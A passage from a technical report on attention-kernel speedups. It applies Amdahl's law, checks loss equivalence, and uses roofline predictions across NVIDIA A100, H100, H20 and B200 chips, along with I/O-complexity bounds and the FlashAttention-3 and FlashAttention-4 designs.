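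Velikonivtsev and colleagues found a benchmark program that doesn't halve the operation count for causal attention, which doubles the apparent speed. By that count, their own kernels would appear to reach up to 4,885 TFLOP/s, more than the chip can do.

Halving is also only approximate. A kernel computes scores in blocks, and it discards some of the scores in any block that crosses the edge of the mask. According to Stashuk and colleagues' block counts, their kernel performs about 56% of the unmasked arithmetic at 1,024 tokens, but halving counts only 50%. Its causal throughput therefore looks about 11% lower than the arithmetic units' actual rate. At 32,768 tokens, the kernel performs 50.4%, so the discrepancy almost disappears.

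### From the kernel to the whole model

Attention is only part of a training step, so a faster attention kernel speeds up the whole step by less. Hu distinguishes several levels of measurement: the kernel alone, attention together with the matrix products around it, a complete update of the model on one chip, and a training run on many chips with data loading and communication. The forward kernel ran up to 2.13 times as fast, while the complete update of a model with 8 billion parameters ran up to 1.14 times as fast. The two figures come from different kernels, because the training version keeps some numbers at 8 bits, but the drop is typical.

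Amdahl's law relates the levels. If attention takes a fraction f of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times as fast, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

With f = 0.2 and s = 2, the step takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of its former time, a gain of 1.11. Even an infinitely fast kernel would only raise the gain to 1.25.

Measuring f requires a profiler, a tool that records how long each kernel runs, but an estimate is possible from the design of the model. Let d now be the width of the whole model, all heads together. In the forward pass of a standard transformer layer, each token needs:

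- 8d² operations for four d × d matrices, three that produce Q, K and V and one that combines the heads' outputs;
- 16d² operations for the feed-forward block, whose two matrices are d × 4d and 4d × d;
- 4Nd operations for attention itself, half for the scores and half for the weighted sum.

Attention's share of the operations is therefore

$$\frac{4Nd}{4Nd + 24d^2} = \frac{N}{N + 6d}$$

The backward pass doubles all three terms, so attention's share stays the same, except that recomputation raises it slightly. A causal mask halves the attention term and makes the share N / (N + 12d). The formula assumes a standard layer. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that the share also depends on the feed-forward block's width and on whether the model is a mixture of experts.

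The table applies this to a model 768 wide, like GPT-2 small, and to a large model 8,192 wide. The last three columns use Amdahl's law, treating the unmasked share as a share of time.

| Model and text length | Share of operations | Share with causal mask | Gain if kernel is 7.3% faster | Gain if twice as fast | Gain if infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1,000 tokens | 18% | 10% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
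| Large, 8,000 tokens | 14% | 8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Large, 128,000 tokens | 72% | 57% | 1.05 | 1.57 | 3.60 |

Only the ratio of N to d matters, so a small model with short texts and a large one with longer texts give nearly the same result. Developers who train mostly at 8,000 tokens would hardly notice an improvement like Stashuk and colleagues', and even at 128,000 tokens the gain would be only about 5%.

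### Why attention takes more time than its share of operations

An operation in attention can take longer than one in the rest of the model. If the rest of the model performs r times as many operations per second as attention, attention's share of the time is rN / (rN + 6d).

Dao and colleagues provide enough data for a rough check. They also trained GPT-2 medium, which is 1,024 wide, on texts of 1,024 tokens, so attention accounts for one seventh, or 14%, of the operations. If it also took 14% of the time, a faster attention kernel could have sped up training by a factor of 1.17 at most. But training took 11.5 days with Megatron-LM and 6.9 days with FlashAttention, a gain of 1.67. In their kernel benchmark, with heads and texts of the same size, the speedup was 5.7. With these two speedups, Amdahl's law gives f, attention's share of the time, as 48%.

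That figure is plausible. In the benchmark, standard attention took 41.7 ms to do six matrix products of 137 billion operations each, which is about 20 TFLOP/s, or 6% of the A100's peak. FlashAttention reached 36% by the same count. Amdahl's law also implies that attention takes about 14% of the time after the change, the same as its share of the operations. This match is partly luck, because Megatron-LM already merged some of the steps that the benchmark's standard attention kept separate.

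Further speedups to attention kernels therefore yield smaller gains as the kernels get better. Doubling FlashAttention's speed again would have made this training run only 1.08 times as fast. A forecaster will overestimate the gain from a later kernel if they use attention's share of training time as measured with standard attention.

Amdahl's law can also be used to spot a doubtful comparison. GPT-2 medium took 21.0 days to train with Hugging Face's software, so FlashAttention's gain was 3.0. For the kernel alone to produce that gain, attention would have had to take 81% of the training time. It seems more likely that the Hugging Face software was also slower in other ways, and that part of the threefold gain has nothing to do with FlashAttention.

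### Whole training runs and MLPerf

Dao and colleagues' whole-run results from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, because most current baselines already include FlashAttention. All times in the table are for eight A100s.

| Task | Text length | Baseline | Old time | New time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | NVIDIA's code for the MLPerf 1.1 record | 20.0 min | 17.4 min | 1.15 |
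| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |
| Long-range arena, a set of tasks with long inputs | 1,024–4,096 | Transformer with standard attention | not listed | not listed | 2.4 |

The BERT gain is the smallest and probably the most informative, because the baseline was record-setting code that NVIDIA's engineers had already optimised for a competition. BERT-large is a language model with a width of 1,024 and no causal mask, so attention accounts for about 8% of its operations. A gain of 1.15 times means that the part FlashAttention replaced took at least 13% of the baseline's running time.

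It also shows why whole runs need repeating. The times are averages over ten runs, with a spread of about 1.5 minutes. If the spread is a standard deviation, the average difference of 2.6 minutes is clearly real, but comparing a single pair of runs would show no gain about one time in ten.

MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies report how long their systems take to train a given model to a fixed quality. When a company submits results for the same task twice, using the same number of the same chips, the ratio of the two times is a time-based gain at equal quality, and it comes almost entirely from software. Dao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their BERT test, but didn't submit it to MLPerf. Both programs started from the benchmark's initial parameters and trained until the model predicted 72.0% of hidden words correctly.

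A gain between two MLPerf rounds covers every software change in the period, including better kernels, faster communication between chips and better training settings, so it can't isolate the effect of one technique. Submitters also tune their software for the benchmark's particular model. If the organisers change the model or the target between rounds, the times are no longer comparable.

### Checking that the loss is equal

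A speedup counts as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) only if the faster run reaches the same loss. Compute here has to be measured in chip time, because a kernel like FlashAttention has a CEG of 1 when compute is measured in operations. The loss is easy to check for exact kernels. GPT-2 medium finished with a perplexity (another measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 14.3 with both FlashAttention and Megatron-LM, and the two perplexity curves matched throughout training. The 1.67x speedup over Megatron-LM on the A100 is therefore also a CEG of 1.67.

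The newer kernels are less exact. Stashuk and colleagues' kernel approximates the exponential, and without a mask its worst error in the gradient for Q was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. Both kernels passed the accuracy test, but it used random numbers rather than a training run, so the 7.3% isn't yet a CEG.

Velikonivtsev and colleagues trained three models of a billion parameters each on the same 100 billion tokens and averaged the loss over the last thousand steps.

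| Attention | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| 16-bit FlashAttention-4 | 2.392 |
| 8-bit | 2.397 |
| Mixed 4-bit and 8-bit | 2.406 |

They call the increases marginal, and because there is only one figure for each setting, some of the difference could be chance. But late in training, even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. If 10% more training would lower the loss by 0.01 (an assumed but plausible rate), the 8-bit model would need about 5% more training to catch up, and the mixed model about 14%. The table of shares above suggests that at ordinary text lengths, even a kernel twice as fast speeds up the whole run by less than 14%, so a small loss in quality could cancel the whole gain.

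The loss also has to come from a fair test. In some low-precision kernels, several neighbouring tokens share one scale. A large value in a later token changes that scale and therefore how the kernel rounds the earlier tokens, so information about later tokens leaks back despite the mask. Velikonivtsev and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text using a kernel with this leak. Tested with the same kernel, the models reached a loss of 0.811 to 0.827, apparently better than the 0.852 of a 16-bit model. But they had learned to use the leak, so with exact attention their loss rose to between 0.888 and 0.940, compared with 0.862 for a model trained without it. A fair comparison therefore requires evaluating both models with exact attention, whatever kernel trained them.

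Checking a single step isn't enough either. In one experiment, the forward and backward passes handled the edge of the mask slightly differently. The gradient for Q pointed in nearly the right direction on any one step (a cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 is perfect), but the size of the gradients grew from 0.5 to 200,000 during training. Hu also found that every training run diverged when it used the 4-bit format that the fastest forward kernel uses for the softmax weights and values, so that format has no compute-equivalent gain in training.

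## Predicting the gain on another chip from its specifications

Engineers often can't measure a technique's gain on a second chip. The chip may be on order or unavailable to buyers in their country, or nobody may have written the new kernel for it. But chip makers usually publish peak speeds and memory bandwidths, which are enough to roughly estimate the running time with and without the technique.

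### The roofline model

The standard method is the roofline model. It treats a chip as two machines working at the same time, one doing arithmetic at the peak rate P and the other moving data to and from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the bandwidth W. A program that needs F operations and moves B bytes can't finish before the slower of the two does, so its running time T is at least

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{W}\right)$$

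The program is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is. The name comes from a graph of attainable speed against arithmetic intensity, which slopes upward and then flattens at the peak rate.

The predicted time-based gain is the old method's minimum time divided by the new method's. This prediction has three cases for a technique like FlashAttention, which does slightly more arithmetic but moves much less data.

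| Old method | New method | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-bound | Memory-bound | B_old / B_new |
| Memory-bound | Compute-bound | (B_old / F_new) × (P / W) |
| Compute-bound | Compute-bound | F_old / F_new |

The gain depends on P and W only through their ratio P/W, the chip's break-even intensity. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and twice the bandwidth would run both methods twice as fast and leave the gain unchanged. Comparing two chips' ratios is therefore more useful than comparing their speeds for predicting whether a gain carries over.

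### Ratios for recent NVIDIA chips

The table gives dense 16-bit matrix rates, which are for ordinary matrices without forced zeros. They apply to BF16, the format most developers train in, and to the older FP16.

| Chip | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Ratio (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 312 | 1.555 | 201 |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2.039 | 153 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
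| H100 NVL | 835 | 3.9 | 214 |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 2.0 | 378 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 8 | about 280 |

The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet. For the H100 SXM, NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, such figures assume sparsity, and the rate without it is half as high. The B200 figures are the ones usually quoted and are approximate.

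The H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under export controls, is harder to document. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a would-be buyer reported finding no official datasheet, and the only reply suggested contacting the sales team. The figures in the table appear in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Both outlets may well be repeating the same leak, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

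Chips with the same name can have different ratios. Three products called H100 range from 214 to 378, and the two A100s differ by a third because the 80 GB version has faster memory.

Over a longer period, arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while off-chip memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth would double about every two and a half years, which would steadily favour techniques that reduce memory traffic. But recent chips don't follow the trend closely. The ratio rose from the A100 to the H100 SXM, then barely changed with the B200.

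### The predicted gain on three chips

This worked example uses the memory traffic from Dao and colleagues' A100 benchmark, which is 40.3 GB for standard attention and 4.4 GB for FlashAttention. Their operation counts are too low to use, so the counts here are calculated from the matrix shapes. With 1,024 tokens and heads 64 wide, one matrix product takes 2 × 1,024² × 64 operations per head for each text, or about 137 billion across 16 heads and 64 texts. Standard attention has six such products, for a total of 0.82 trillion operations, and FlashAttention has seven, for a total of 0.96 trillion.

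Dividing by each chip's peak rate and bandwidth gives the minimum times below, in milliseconds. The larger time for each method is the prediction.

| Chip | Standard: arithmetic | Standard: memory | FlashAttention: arithmetic | FlashAttention: memory | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 2.6 | 25.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| A100, 80 GB | 2.6 | 19.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| H100 SXM | 0.8 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
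| H20 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Standard attention performs about 20 operations per byte and FlashAttention about 219, so standard attention is memory-bound on every chip in the table. FlashAttention is barely compute-bound on the 40 GB A100, whose ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is 201 operations per byte. On the H100 SXM it is memory-bound, and the gain equals the ratio of the two methods' memory traffic, 9.2. The predicted gain on the B200 is also 9.2. Unless the methods' memory traffic changes, faster arithmetic cannot raise the gain above this value.

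The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100 but less than half the A100's arithmetic speed. By this estimate, standard attention would run 2.6 times as fast on the H20 as on the 40 GB A100, while FlashAttention would run about half as fast. Both changes reduce FlashAttention's gain, so the transfer ratio from the 40 GB A100 is only 0.18, compared with 1.09 for the H100 SXM.

The H20 estimate also relies on 148 TFLOP/s being a dense rate, as people generally take it to be. If it were a sparse rate, the dense rate would be 74 TFLOP/s, both methods would be compute-bound, and the predicted gain would be 0.86, a small loss.

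### Comparing the prediction with the measured gain

On the A100, FlashAttention's measured gain was 5.7, below both predictions. Dao and colleagues don't specify which A100 ran this benchmark, but they used the 40 GB version to train GPT-2 and for their main attention timings, so 8.4 is probably the prediction to compare. Standard attention took 41.7 ms against a minimum of 25.9 ms, and FlashAttention took 7.3 ms against a minimum of 3.1 ms. The gain was smaller than predicted because FlashAttention exceeded its minimum time by proportionally more. The roofline gives a lower limit on each time but no limit on their ratio, so a predicted gain can be too high or too low.

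One reason is the assumption that arithmetic and data transfer overlap perfectly. If they never overlapped, each method would take the sum of its arithmetic and transfer times instead of the larger of the two.

| Chip | Gain with perfect overlap | Gain with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| H100 SXM | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| H20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The measured gain of 5.7 lies between the two A100 figures. For the H100 SXM, the predicted gain varies a lot with the assumption about overlap, but the transfer ratio changes little, from 1.09 with perfect overlap to 1.17 without. Multiplying the measured gain by the transfer ratio therefore seems safer than using the predicted gain, and it gives 6.2 to 6.7 on the H100 SXM. For the H20, the same method gives a wide range of 1.1 to 2.4, all of it far below 5.7.

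(If the benchmark ran on the 80 GB A100, the transfer ratio to the H100 SXM would be 1.3 to 1.4. An unrecorded memory size can thus change the estimate more than the choice between two opposite assumptions about overlap.)

The H20 estimate improves if the roofline is applied to each kernel separately. Standard attention runs its steps one after another, so the chip can't do the arithmetic of one step while it moves the data for the next. Each of the six matrix products moves about 2.4 GB, consisting of one large matrix of scores or weights and two small matrices. On the H20, each product's arithmetic takes 0.93 ms and moving its data takes 0.60 ms, so the matrix products are compute-bound even though standard attention as a whole looks memory-bound. Steps like softmax, which do little arithmetic, move the other 25.8 GB in 6.5 ms. The predicted total time for standard attention rises from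 10.1 ms to 12.0 ms, which raises the predicted gain from 1.5 to about 1.8. The A100 and H100 estimates stay the same because every step of standard attention is memory-bound on those chips.

The example also assumes that each method moves the same amount of data on every chip, which is doubtful even for standard attention. The steps Dao and colleagues list would move about 25 GB, not 40.3 GB. The rest presumably comes from extra steps, such as masking, or from intermediate results stored at 32 bits. If a developer's software on the H100 merged those extra steps, the baseline would be faster and the predicted gain would be below 6 instead of 9.2.

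Predicting the gain for a whole training run also requires predicting attention's share of the time on the new chip. When Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on the A100, standard attention took an estimated 48% of the time. The 12.0 ms above implies that attention would take less than half as long on the H20. The rest of the model would take 2.1 times as long if it is compute-bound and reaches the same utilisation. Attention's share would then be about 17%, and a kernel gain of 1.8 would speed up the whole run by only about 8%, whereas FlashAttention sped up the A100 run by 67%.

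### On-chip memory and the number of passes

FlashAttention's traffic depends on how much on-chip memory (SRAM) the kernel has for its blocks. Dao and colleagues prove that standard attention needs Θ(Nd + N²) transfers to and from HBM, while FlashAttention needs Θ(N²d²/M). Here N is again the number of tokens, d is the width of one head, and M is the number of matrix entries that fit in on-chip memory, with M between d and Nd. Θ means that the true number stays within constant factors of the expression as the inputs grow.

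The second expression comes from counting passes:

1. The kernel gives about a quarter of on-chip memory to a block of K and another quarter to the matching block of V. A row has d entries, so each block has M/4d rows.
2. K has N rows in total, which makes 4Nd/M blocks.
3. For every block, the kernel goes through all of Q and the running output, and moves a few times Nd entries.
4. The number of blocks times the entries moved per block is a constant times N²d²/M.

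M is a number of entries, so it has to be converted from the bytes that chip makers list. Each processor on an A100 has 192 KB of memory, and one group of threads can use at most 160 KB of it as workspace, according to NVIDIA slides from ALCF (2021), the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory. At two bytes per entry, M is about 80,000, but the real figure is lower because the kernel keeps some intermediate values at four bytes. Dao and colleagues take M to be around 100 KB, or about 50,000 entries.

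Using bytes by mistake doubles M. That matters because the saving in traffic is proportional to M/d². With 50,000 entries, M/d² is about 12 for heads 64 wide and only about 3 for heads 128 wide. (M is also the memory of a single processor, not the chip's total of about 20 MB, since each processor works through its own blocks.)

The benchmark allows a rough check. With blocks of 256 rows, 1,024 tokens take four passes. The forward kernel loads K and V once, and in each pass it reads Q, reads the running output and writes it back. That is 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 transfers of an N × d matrix. The backward kernel loads K and V and writes their gradients once. In each pass it also reads Q, the output, the output's gradient and the gradient of Q, then writes the gradient of Q back, for a total of 4 + 5 × 4 = 24 transfers. Each transfer is 0.134 GB across all heads and texts, so the 38 transfers come to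 5.1 GB. The measured figure is lower, at 4.4 GB, possibly because the chip's cache served some of the repeated reads.

Halving M doubles the number of passes to eight and raises the number of transfers to 70. Traffic rises by a factor of 1.84 rather than 2, from the measured 4.4 GB to about 8.1 GB, because the kernel still loads K and V only once. FlashAttention would then be memory-bound on the 40 GB A100 as well as the H100, and the predicted gain on both would fall to about 5. On the H20 it would stay at 1.5, since moving 8.1 GB takes 2 ms there and the arithmetic takes 6.5 ms. Doubling M would raise the predicted gain on the H100 from 9.2 to about 12 but wouldn't raise it on the other two chips. A difference in on-chip memory therefore affects the predicted gain only if the target chip is memory-bound or close to it.

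Real chips can differ by nearly this much. The ALCF slides list 96 KB of workspace for the older V100, which is 60% of the A100's. The V100 would therefore need about two thirds more traffic for the same computation.

Dao and colleagues' timings mostly support the theory. On the A100, the speedup was smaller for heads 128 wide than for heads 64 wide, as expected, because wider rows mean fewer rows per block. The speedup was also smaller on NVIDIA's T4, which has less on-chip memory. On the RTX 3090, it was slightly larger than on the A100, at 2.5 to 4.5 times compared with 2 to 4 times. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the RTX 3090's lower bandwidth, about 0.9 TB/s. That explanation is incomplete, because the RTX 3090's matrix units are also slower than the A100's, and in the roofline model lower bandwidth increases the gain only if it raises the ratio P/W.

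### Whether a better kernel could move less data

A prediction based on FlashAttention's traffic could go out of date if someone found an exact method that moved far less data. Dao and colleagues partly ruled this out by proving that no exact method can beat FlashAttention by more than a constant factor at every value of M at once. Their proof uses only the largest values, where M is about Nd. There, FlashAttention moves about Nd entries, and any method must move that many just to read its inputs and write its output. The proof left open whether a better method exists for the smaller values of M that real chips have.

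Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, closed the gap. They proved that exact attention with ordinary matrix multiplication needs

$$\Theta\left(\min\left(\frac{N^2 d}{\sqrt{M}},\ \frac{N^2 d^2}{M}\right)\right)$$

transfers. The two expressions are equal at M = d², where both come to N². For larger M the second is smaller, and it is FlashAttention's own figure, so no exact method of this kind can beat FlashAttention there by more than a constant factor.

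The proof uses the red-blue pebble game, a 1981 model of a small fast memory next to a large slow one. A red pebble marks a value in fast memory, and a blue pebble marks one in slow memory. There are at most M red pebbles, and exchanging a pebble for one of the other colour counts as one transfer. Saha and Ye show that between refills of fast memory, an algorithm can compute at most M²/d² scores, up to a constant factor. Roughly, M entries hold M/d rows of Q and M/d rows of K, and pairing every row of Q with every row of K gives (M/d)² scores. Computing all N² scores therefore requires at least about N²d²/M² refills of M entries each, or N²d²/M transfers.

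They also found that fast matrix multiplication methods, which use fewer multiplications than the ordinary one, can't reduce the transfers by more than a constant factor when M is above d².

Saha and Ye give a better algorithm than FlashAttention for chips whose on-chip memory M is below d². At that size, computing the scores already takes more than N² transfers, so writing them all to HBM adds little. Attention is then as hard as multiplying Q by Kᵀ, and the usual block method for matrix multiplication is optimal.

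Few chips and models seem likely to need this algorithm. With heads 128 wide, M would have to be below 16,384 entries, or 32 KB. With heads 256 wide, the limit is 128 KB, which is above the V100's 96 KB. But the two formulas differ by only about 15% in that case, which is less than the constant factors they leave out.

These results cover only the forward pass. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes*, proved the corresponding result for the backward pass:

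$$\Theta\left(\min\left(\frac{N d^2 (N + d)}{M},\ \frac{N d (N + d)}{\sqrt{M}}\right)\right)$$

This result has N + d where the forward result has N. The extra d is there because Li and colleagues include the matrices that produce Q and K from the previous layer. It doesn't change the order of growth when the text has at least as many tokens as a head has columns, which is nearly always true. Again, FlashAttention is optimal when M is at least d², and a different algorithm is better when M is smaller.

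A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the traffic of any later exact kernel will still depend on M. However, the theorems leave room for better constant factors. A kernel that halved the traffic by ordering its loops better would still satisfy them all, and it would nearly double the speed on a memory-bound chip.

### Limits that two numbers can't describe

The roofline and the theorems assume two levels of memory and one kind of arithmetic. Real kernels run into other limits, which an engineer can add as terms inside the maximum if their rates are available.

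Softmax doesn't run on the matrix units, and the A100's other units are far slower. Even in BF16 they reach only 39 TFLOP/s, according to NVIDIA's description of the chip. If softmax and its backward pass each take five 32-bit operations per score, the benchmark needs about 11 billion such operations. The table compares the time for these operations with the time for FlashAttention's matrix products.

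| Chip | 32-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Softmax (ms) | Matrix products (ms) | Softmax as share of matrix time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 18% |
| H100 SXM | 67 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 16% |
| H20 | 44 | 0.24 | 6.5 | 4% |

The real delay is longer, because exponentials run on separate, scarcer units whose rate isn't in NVIDIA's specification tables. But the comparison suggests that FlashAttention could come closer to its predicted speed on the H20 than on the other two, since softmax would delay the H20's slow matrix units less. Its gain on the H20 might therefore be higher than the A100 measurement implies.

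On-chip memory also has a bandwidth limit, roughly 19 TB/s on the A100. FlashAttention saves about 36 GB of HBM traffic. Moving the same 36 GB through on-chip memory instead would take 1.9 ms, more than half of the 3.1 ms needed for arithmetic. A chip with faster matrix units but the same on-chip bandwidth could reach this limit before either roofline limit.

Whether transfers and arithmetic overlap depends on both the chip and the kernel. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H100's generation introduced a Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that copies data between HBM and on-chip memory while the processor does other work. A kernel written for the A100 contains no instructions for this unit, so it leaves much of the H100's arithmetic capacity unused until engineers rewrite it. Specification sheets don't show how far a given kernel has been adapted. Their peak rates also assume the chip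 runs at its boost clock, which it may not sustain under load.

Large models add another level of memory. According to Dao and colleagues, developers typically split the attention computation of a large model across four to eight chips in one server, so each chip also exchanges data with the others' HBM. The direct links between chips carry 600 GB per second on the A100 and 900 on the H100 SXM, so they became 1.5 times as fast while matrix arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast. If a computation spends 10% of its time waiting for these links on the A100, and everything else speeds up by 3.2 times, the links take up about 19% of the time on the H100. A faster attention kernel doesn't shorten that part.

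## Testing the same kernels on successive NVIDIA chips

The roofline prediction assumes that a kernel can use a chip's full arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Researchers have tested attention kernels on four generations of NVIDIA chips. Reducing memory traffic helped on every generation, but each new data-centre chip had arithmetic units that the existing kernel used poorly until engineers rewrote it.

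### The first FlashAttention on three chips

Dao and colleagues measured speedups over standard attention of 2 to 4 times on the A100 and 2.5 to 4.5 times on the RTX 3090, with a smaller speedup on the T4. Dividing the ends of the RTX 3090 range by those of the A100 range gives a transfer ratio of 1.1 to 1.25.

Text length affected the gain more than the chip did. In a separate A100 test, the gain rose from 2.0 with texts of 128 tokens to 3.3 with texts of 2,048 tokens. The chip may not explain the whole difference between the A100 and RTX 3090 results, because the A100 processed 8 texts at a time and the RTX 3090 processed 12.

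The best available baseline also varies from chip to chip. The A100 already had a fast attention kernel, Apex FMHA, which ran only on that chip, with heads 64 wide and texts of up to 512 tokens. Compared with FMHA, FlashAttention was 4% slower at 128 tokens, 8% faster at 256 and 5% faster at 512. A developer with short texts and an A100 therefore had little to gain in speed, while one with an RTX 3090 couldn't use FMHA and might have gained much more. (A kernel 5% faster can't explain why BERT trained 15% faster than NVIDIA's record. If the record run used FMHA, as almost all such submissions did, something else must have helped.)

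### FlashAttention-2 on the A100 and the H100

FlashAttention-2 divides the work differently from the first version, which gave each head of each text to one processor. A single long text with 16 heads therefore occupied only 16 of the A100's 108 processors. FlashAttention-2 also splits each head's queries across processors. Within a processor, the first version divided the keys and values among several groups of threads, which then combined their partial results through on-chip memory. FlashAttention-2 divides the queries instead, so each group can finish its own rows. With these changes and fewer slow non-matrix operations, it ran 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as the first version on the A100.

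Some of this work was specific to the chip. Dao chose block sizes by hand, usually 64 or 128 rows, for each head width and amount of on-chip memory. A kernel whose blocks are too large slows down sharply or doesn't run at all.

He then ran the same code on the H100, where it reached up to 335 TFLOP/s for the forward and backward passes together. On the A100, it had reached up to 230 TFLOP/s in the forward pass and about 197 in the backward pass, or about 205 combined. The kernel was about 1.6 times as fast on the H100, although the H100's peak speed for matrix arithmetic is 3.2 times the A100's. Utilisation fell from about 66% on the A100 to 34% on the H100.

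The factor of 1.6 is close to the growth in memory bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) bandwidth rose from 2.0 to 3.35 TB/s, and on-chip bandwidth from about 19 to 31 TB/s. Standard attention is mostly limited by HBM bandwidth, so it probably sped up by about 1.6 as well. If so, FlashAttention-2 kept almost all of its gain over standard attention, with a transfer ratio near 1, even though its utilisation halved. The roofline estimate of this ratio for the first FlashAttention, also starting from the 80 GB A100, was 1.3 to 1.4. That was too high for FlashAttention-2 because the kernel couldn't use the H100's extra arithmetic.

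### What the H100 redesign added

Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, identify three features of the H100 that FlashAttention-2 left unused:

- The Tensor Memory Accelerator, the copying unit mentioned earlier, needs only a single thread to start each copy.
- New matrix instructions read their inputs directly from on-chip memory and let the threads continue with other work while the multiplication runs.
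- The matrix units can process 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) at twice the 16-bit rate.

FlashAttention-3 uses the first two features by giving groups of threads separate jobs. One group only loads blocks of K and V into a buffer, and the others only compute. Loading needs few registers (the private storage of each thread), so most of the loading group's registers are reassigned to the computing groups.

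The computing groups also alternate, so one calculates its softmax while the other uses the matrix units. With heads 128 wide and 8,192 tokens, this raised the forward speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. Each group also starts the next block's scores before it has finished the current block's softmax, which requires extra registers to hold both.

In another test, the complete kernel reached 661 TFLOP/s. Throughput fell to 582 TFLOP/s without the overlap inside each group, and to 570 without the separate loading group. The two features therefore raised throughput by 14% and 16%, respectively, and these gains depend on hardware the A100 doesn't have.

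Over a range of text lengths, FlashAttention-3 was 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass. A year earlier, Dao had predicted that the new instructions would bring a further speedup of 1.5 to 2 times. FlashAttention-3 reached a maximum 16-bit speed of 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% utilisation, compared with 35% for FlashAttention-2. Further tuning later raised the maximum to 840 TFLOP/s, or 85% utilisation.

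Shah and colleagues tested a version of FlashAttention-2 written in Triton, a programming system that compiles kernels from simpler code. Unlike the original, this version uses the H100's new instructions. FlashAttention-3 was up to 1.5 times as fast as the Triton version and up to 2.0 times as fast as the original, so moving the old algorithm to the new instructions may account for a speedup of roughly 1.3 times.

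With 8-bit numbers, the forward pass reached nearly 1,200 TFLOP/s, about 61% of the H100's 8-bit peak. On data with artificial outliers, the typical error was about 48 times that of the 16-bit kernel. Shah and colleagues left the effect on large training runs for later work, so the 8-bit speedup isn't yet a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for training.

### Why softmax became a bottleneck

Shah and colleagues report that the H100's separate exponential unit computes 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, compared with 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. When heads are 128 wide, attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix products.

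NVIDIA then doubled the matrix rate of each processor without speeding up the exponential unit. According to *FlashAttention-4*, a 2026 post by that kernel's developers, 16-bit matrix throughput rose from 1 PFLOP/s on the H100 to 2.25 on the B200. The number of exponential units and the on-chip memory bandwidth stayed the same.

The next table shows the effect for one block of 128 queries and 128 keys, with heads 128 wide. Each processor on the H100 and B200 computes 16 exponentials per clock cycle, so the block's 16,384 exponentials take 1,024 cycles. The B300, a later chip in the same Blackwell generation as the B200, computes them twice as fast, according to Velikonivtsev and colleagues. The B300 figures are based on the assumption that its matrix units run at the same rates as the B200's.

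| Chip | Precision | Matrix products (cycles) | Exponentials (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 512 | 1,024 |
| B300 | 16-bit | 1,024 | 512 |
| B300 | 8-bit | 512 | 512 |

On the B200, the exponentials take as long as the 16-bit matrix products. A kernel that did one after the other would take 3,072 cycles for the block on an H100 and 2,048 on a B200, so doubling the matrix rate would make it only 1.5 times as fast. With perfect overlap, it would be twice as fast. With heads 64 wide, the matrix products take half as many cycles but the exponentials take the same number as before, so the exponentials limit the B200 even with perfect overlap.

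### How FlashAttention-4 works around it

FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials in software, using units for ordinary multiplication and addition that would otherwise be partly idle. It works in powers of 2, because a computer can multiply by a whole power of 2 by changing the number's exponent bits. The kernel splits x into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1, and approximates the fractional part with a polynomial:

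$$2^x = 2^n \cdot 2^f, \qquad 2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3$$

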